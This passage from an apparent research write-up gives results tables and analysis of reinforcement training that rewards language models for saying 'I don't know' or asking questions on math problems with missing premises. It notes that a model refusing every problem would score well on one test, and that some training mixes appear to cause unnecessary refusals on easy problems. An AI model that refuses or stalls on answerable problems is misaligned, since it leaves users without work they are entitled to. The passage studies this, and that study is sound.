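| | Solvable-only | 5.3 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 94.8% |
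| | "I don't know" rewarded | 49.4 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 89.7% |
| | Asking rewarded most | 57.2 | 56.9 | 46.6 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before reinforcement | 3.3 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 80.4% |
| | Solvable-only | 6.2 | 24.7 | 7.1 | 84.2% |
| | "I don't know" rewarded | 51.3 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 83.3% |
| | Asking rewarded most | 53.6 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 81.4% |

The new reward yields modest gains over rewarding "I don't know". A model that refused every problem would score 50 on MPB, only 1.7 points below the trained Qwen3-8B. The training reward and the test also use the same five categories, which favours the new method. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that during training, useful questions and conditional answers increased more slowly than plain refusals.

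The source of the unanswerable problems made a much bigger difference. With the same amount of data, Qwen3-8B scored 15.4 on MPB after training on problems in the style of TREECUT, 47.4 with SUM and 51.7 with the new problems. TREECUT's template sentences may have taught the model to recognize only one kind of missing information in one type of word problem. If training simply made models more likely to refuse, the choice of problems should have mattered less.

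Shorter runs again showed a drawback to including many missing-premise problems. As their share rose from 10% to 30% to 50%, the MPB score after 100 steps rose from 28.3 to 43.8 to 53.2, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.1% to 82.1%. The 50% run left GSM8K accuracy slightly below its level before reinforcement learning, even though accuracy on the much harder AIME rose from 37% to 53%. Unnecessary refusals or questions on easy word problems would explain this pattern.

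The solvable-only runs are also relevant to whether permission to say "I don't know" removes the drop. Scores fell sharply in both Qwen3 models, but their starting checkpoints had already received supervised training on the researchers' synthetic data, so the runs may partly have undone that recent training. Llama had not received this training, and its scores rose. Its rise on UMWP might come from stating assumptions more often rather than refusing more often, because an average score doesn't distinguish the two.

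Tong and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's plain refusal rate when prompts included the permission sentence from the four-model experiment. After training on solvable problems only, the rate rose from 72.6% to 74.1% on UMWP and from 45.8% to 52.1% on SUM. The same training had cut the model's UMWP score by about three-quarters under the five-category test. The two tests score replies differently, but the permission sentence seems to have prevented the drop in this model. One possible reason is that the training prompts did not include the sentence, so the model would have had little training in ignoring it, unlike the models that Shi and colleagues trained.
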